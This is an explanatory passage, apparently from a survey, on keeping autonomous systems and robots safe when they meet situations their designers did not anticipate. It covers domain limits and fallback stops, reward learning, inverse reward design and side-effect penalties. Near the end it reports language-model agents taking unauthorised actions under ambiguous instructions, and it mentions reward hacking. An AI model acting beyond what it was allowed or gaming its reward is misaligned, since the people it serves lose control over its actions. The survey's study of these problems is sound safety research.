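
Designers can also leave the world as it is and restrict when the machine may operate in it. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* describes a trade-off between how open the surroundings are and how much a system can do without people. Driverless underground trains and caged robots are highly automated because their operating conditions are narrow. According to Fraunhofer, very open surroundings usually allow only lower levels of automation, such as driving on public roads under human supervision. Waymo's taxis already operate on public roads without a driver, but only inside a mapped area.

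A system restricted to a declared domain has to detect when it is about to leave it. A car can easily check its speed, the time of day, its position on a map and whether its cameras are working. Rainfall and the slipperiness of the road are much harder to check.

A car that reaches the limit needs a safe way to end the trip. Vehicle engineers call the state it ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 3 of the industry's automation scale, the system first prompts a person to take over, while at level 4 it must be able to reach that state by itself.

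Handing control to a person and stopping the car both take time. A car travelling at 30 metres a second that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop. If it first gives a person ten seconds to take over, it travels another 300 metres. The monitor therefore has to predict the edge of the domain about half a kilometre ahead, which is easy when the edge is the end of a mapped road but hard when it is a bank of fog. A handover also requires a person who is watching the road, and the operator in Tempe was not watching it.

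Stopping can be dangerous too. A car that stops on a trolley track has left its own domain safely but put the trolley's passengers at risk. The designers choose the minimal risk condition using their own list of risks, and that list can omit things just as the original domain can. If the warehouse cart always stops in place when a sensor fails, it may stop in front of a fire exit.

Adding checks to the monitor makes it more thorough but also causes more unnecessary stops. If each check gives a false alarm on one trip in 1,000, ten independent checks would end about 1 per cent of trips needlessly, and 100 would end about 10 per cent.

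None of these checks helps with a factor that nobody declared, such as water on the warehouse floor. Staff can restrict the domain themselves, as Waymo did after its flooding incident, but only once they know about the hazard.

A system could instead stop whenever its readings look abnormal. Weyns and Andersson propose this for conditions outside the original design, where the system would go to a safe state until it could deal with them. This can catch a factor the designers did not declare if the factor changes the readings, though the limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs still apply. In *The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems*, Weyns, Bäck and colleagues (2022) described anomaly detection in highly complex data as an open problem.

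The best evidence for monitoring and fallback is that services such as Waymo's use them and have good safety records. But crash rates don't show how much of that safety comes from the fallback and how much from the driving software.

### Widening the domain

Stopping keeps a system out of situations it can't handle, but people often want it to handle those situations. Engineers usually widen a domain by updating the software after a failure, as Uber did for pedestrians and Waymo for construction zones. They can do this only after somebody notices the missing factor and traces it to the design.

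Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, developed a way for someone who isn't an engineer to add a missing factor. Their robot's reward depends on a list of features, which are numbers such as the tilt of a cup or its distance from the table. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and a person pushes it aside. The robot has no feature for laptops. The method then works as follows:

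1. The robot estimates how well its existing features explain the push. A sideways push changes neither the tilt of the cup nor its height, so they explain it badly.
2. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.
3. The person holds the arm above the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in several directions.
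4. A small neural network learns a feature that is close to 1 at the start of each movement, close to 0 at the end, and decreases in between.
5. The robot adds this feature to its reward, uses the original push to decide how much weight to give it, and plans a new path.

This needs little human effort because every movement provides many comparisons. If the robot records ten positions along a movement, each pair shows which position should have the higher value, giving 45 comparisons. Ten movements provide 450, plus 90 more that match their starting points and end points with one another.

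Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm with seven joints and in a simulated user study. The rewards it learned generalised better than those another method learned from demonstrations of the whole task, and it needed much less human input. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn a task from demonstrations, after a person has taught them each feature separately.

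The robot could learn about the laptop because its raw data already included the positions of the objects on the table. If the person pushes the arm away from a wet patch that no sensor detects, the network can only look for a pattern in those positions, so it may learn to avoid that part of the table. The robot would then keep avoiding that area after someone had wiped it dry, and would still carry a laptop through a spill anywhere else.

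A push can also be ambiguous. If a cup stands next to the laptop, moving the arm away from one moves it away from both. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the robot instead repeats the same motion while the person moves objects in a virtual scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the motion hasn't changed, only the moved object can explain the correction.

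In a test with a laptop and a cup, no model could learn from corrections to the robot's motion that the laptop was the relevant object. When the corrections moved the laptop instead, one of the new models learned something close to the right rule. The 2020 method failed even then, because its input didn't contain enough information about the scene. It also couldn't learn to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup, because it couldn't represent whether a cup was open.

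The new models had that information because Ngui and colleagues entered it by hand, along with properties such as "fragile" and "hot". They also produced all the corrections themselves and have yet to run a user study. Their method makes better use of the listed properties, but someone still has to add "open" to the list before anyone can teach the robot to take it into account.

Weyns and Andersson want systems eventually to extend their own domains. In their proposal, a system that encounters something outside its domain looks for a suitable module in a "computing warehouse", an online catalogue of components. Each module has a data sheet that states what it does and under what conditions. The system tries out new designs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and installs one if it meets the "evolution target". If ODDₑ is that target, the domain grows by simple addition:

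new domain = old domain ∪ ODDₑ

The target for their wireless sensor network is 20 to 40 packets a second with interference between 0 and −20 dB. A radio module would qualify if its data sheet lists up to 50 packets a second with interference down to −30 dB.

The sandbox can't supply the target, so it has to come from elsewhere. When the owners want more from the network, they set the target themselves. But when the system detects an anomaly by itself, Weyns and Andersson have it take the target from the data sheet of a module in the catalogue, so the supplier who wrote the data sheet largely decides what the system's domain becomes. A data sheet that listed only throughput and interference would not reveal, for example, that a module's radio signals disturbed medical equipment.

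Weyns and colleagues argue that systems will have to evolve by themselves because they are becoming too complex for people to keep updating. In their proposal, people build the modules and, where needed, set constraints and give advice. They take inspiration from insects, which adapt quickly to danger and evolve over generations as their habitats change. Unlike insects, which evolve without a target, a self-evolving system needs one to determine when to stop. Weyns and Andersson call parts of their design "speculative", and they illustrate it with an example but do not test it.

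### Treating the objective as evidence

Corrections usually come after a robot has done something wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) tried to make a robot cautious about omissions nobody has noticed yet. They treat the reward a designer writes down as only evidence of what she wants, which the robot should interpret in light of the situations she had in mind.

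In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps with only dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava. If it optimizes her reward exactly as written, it may drive straight into the lava, because the reward includes no penalty for doing so.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their approach to the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Listeners consider what else the speaker could have said. The robot similarly considers which true goals would have led Alice to write this reward for her training maps. It assumes that

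P(reward written | true goal, training maps) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well the robot would achieve the true goal on the training maps if it followed the written reward. β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Since the training maps contain no lava, V is the same whether she hates lava, loves it or doesn't care, so her reward is no evidence of how she feels about it.

Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, each square of dirt is worth −1, and the robot thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. A short route crosses four squares of dirt and two of lava, and a long route crosses ten squares of dirt.

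| True value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 26 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the average still drives through the lava, so uncertainty alone doesn't protect it. The researchers made their robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the long one. But this caution would also make the robot avoid squares that turned out to be valuable, even, in their words, "a giant pot of gold".

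The researchers tested the method in a grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a ready-made indicator for lava that the reward hadn't used, and the method reliably kept the robot away from lava. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square, and Alice had forgotten that lava might exist. If her reward used those numbers directly, the method worked about as well as before.

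The method worked much less well when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give lava one of those three labels, and sometimes it chose target. The label discards the information the robot needs to recognise that the square is new, as happens when the cart's camera can label a puddle only as "floor".

The method also requires the true goal to be among the possibilities it covers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method would probably fail if the robot received only the red, green and blue values of each square. The reward is a weighted sum of these values, and yellow is red plus green, so a yellow target would be worth as much as red lava and green grass combined. No weights could make both kinds of ground bad and the target good.

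Later work develops the same approach. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system to do well on a set of plausible rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to make a system learn less from the stated reward when that reward is likely to be wrong. Both could help the cart if its owners had given battery use too little weight. But if none of the candidate rewards includes water, a wet floor won't make their scores differ, and the system would be cautious only if they did.

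Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that a robot would make the best use of its uncertainty by asking the designer questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that does this after watching people demonstrate a task. It relies on people keeping a feature fairly constant when they are paying attention to it. If someone carries a cup across a table five times with a tilt of 1 to 3 degrees, but passes a laptop at distances from 10 to 60 centimetres, the robot infers that the person was controlling the tilt but not the distance.

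The person may not care about the distance to the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The demonstrations can't show which, so the robot says it is uncertain how to handle that distance and asks for more demonstrations with it in mind. Merker and colleagues found that these questions recovered people's preferences much better than random ones. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after hearing the questions.

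The robot can ask only about features on a list supplied by people or a language model. It may also fail to ask about something that never varied. If the laptop always stood at the far edge of the table, its distance from the cup might hardly change, and the robot could mistake this for careful control.

### Penalising change

Designers who can't list everything a system should protect could instead penalise it for changing things. The simplest penalty counts every difference from the starting state, but then the cart would lose points for moving the boxes it is supposed to deliver. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* uses a subtler penalty called attainable utility preservation, which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals, including goals that nobody has.

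The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − (λ/N) × the sum, over N other goals, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at goal i after taking that action, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) is how well it could do after waiting instead. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the cart has one extra goal, to stack boxes in bay C. If it waits, it could score 8 on this goal. Taking a shortcut that crushes a pile of boxes would reduce that score to 3, and taking a detour would reduce it to 7.5 because the detour uses some of the battery. The shortcut earns an ordinary reward of 5, and the detour earns 3.

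| λ | Shortcut | Detour | Waiting | What the cart does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 2.95 | 0 | Crushes the boxes |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | Takes the detour |
| 10 | −45 | −2 | 0 | Stays where it is |

Although nobody specified that the boxes were valuable, the cart avoids crushing them when λ is 1 because crushing them would make it worse at an arbitrary task. Designers hope that damage that matters to people usually also reduces an agent's ability to do many other things.

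The researchers tested this in SafeLife, the world of living cells in which the reward ignored the green ones. The agent first explored at random, and a neural network learned to summarise what the agent saw as a single number. The only extra goal was to make that number high. The researchers then compared this agent with one trained in the ordinary way, without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of ordinary training | Reward, compared with ordinary training |
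|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

One arbitrary goal was enough to prevent a good deal of damage, often without reducing the reward. The simple penalty for every difference from the starting state protected green cells even better in the two tasks with the weakest results. But in the task where new cells kept appearing, the agent usually earned no reward under this penalty, because the world changed whatever the agent did.

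In another set of runs on the first task, the agent with the penalty caused just over half as many side effects as an agent trained in the ordinary way, rather than 28 per cent as many. The main comparison also tested agents on the levels they had trained on, though the penalty still reduced side effects when every training episode used a new level. When the researchers made the penalty strong enough, the agent stopped moving entirely.

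They hadn't tested the method where the agent sees only part of the world, and they noted that it might miss effects far from the agent. If an action changes something that affects neither the agent's observations nor its options, Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s, ∅) are equal for every goal, so the penalty is zero. For example, the cart could splash a worker without incurring a penalty.

Even perfect sensors wouldn't fully solve this. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that the penalty protects the agent's own options. If the cart flattened a worker's bicycle, the worker would have to walk home, but the cart could still do everything it could do before. The paper also describes work by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which a system learns from feedback which side effects to avoid, and may give up a limited amount of task performance to avoid them. The cart's owners might accept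 5 per cent fewer deliveries. This method prevents side effects that people object to, but only after they have seen them and objected.

Others have changed what the penalty counts. The original version treats gains and losses alike, so an agent would also be penalised for becoming better at some other goal. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) penalises only changes for the worse, again compared with doing nothing at each step.

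*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that such measures require states the system can observe, and so work only in fairly simple environments such as gridworlds. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have since extended the idea to language-model agents by using scores from a group of automated overseers instead of the agent's own options. Their method doesn't need a complete model of the world, but its penalty misses any kind of harm that none of the overseers' scores reflects.

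Developers could also train language-model agents to avoid side effects, although *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly only tested for them. The paper's experiments trained agents on examples of what not to do, but none of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when instructions in new tasks could refer to more than one. The paper concludes that agents need positive examples of asking.

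Ambiguous instructions are a large part of the problem. In the office tasks from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, models took unauthorised actions in 38.8 per cent of runs with ambiguous instructions, compared with 8.4 per cent of other runs. Penalising a model for changing its environment wouldn't help it choose which email to forward when two match the user's description, since forwarding either one would change the environment by about the same amount.
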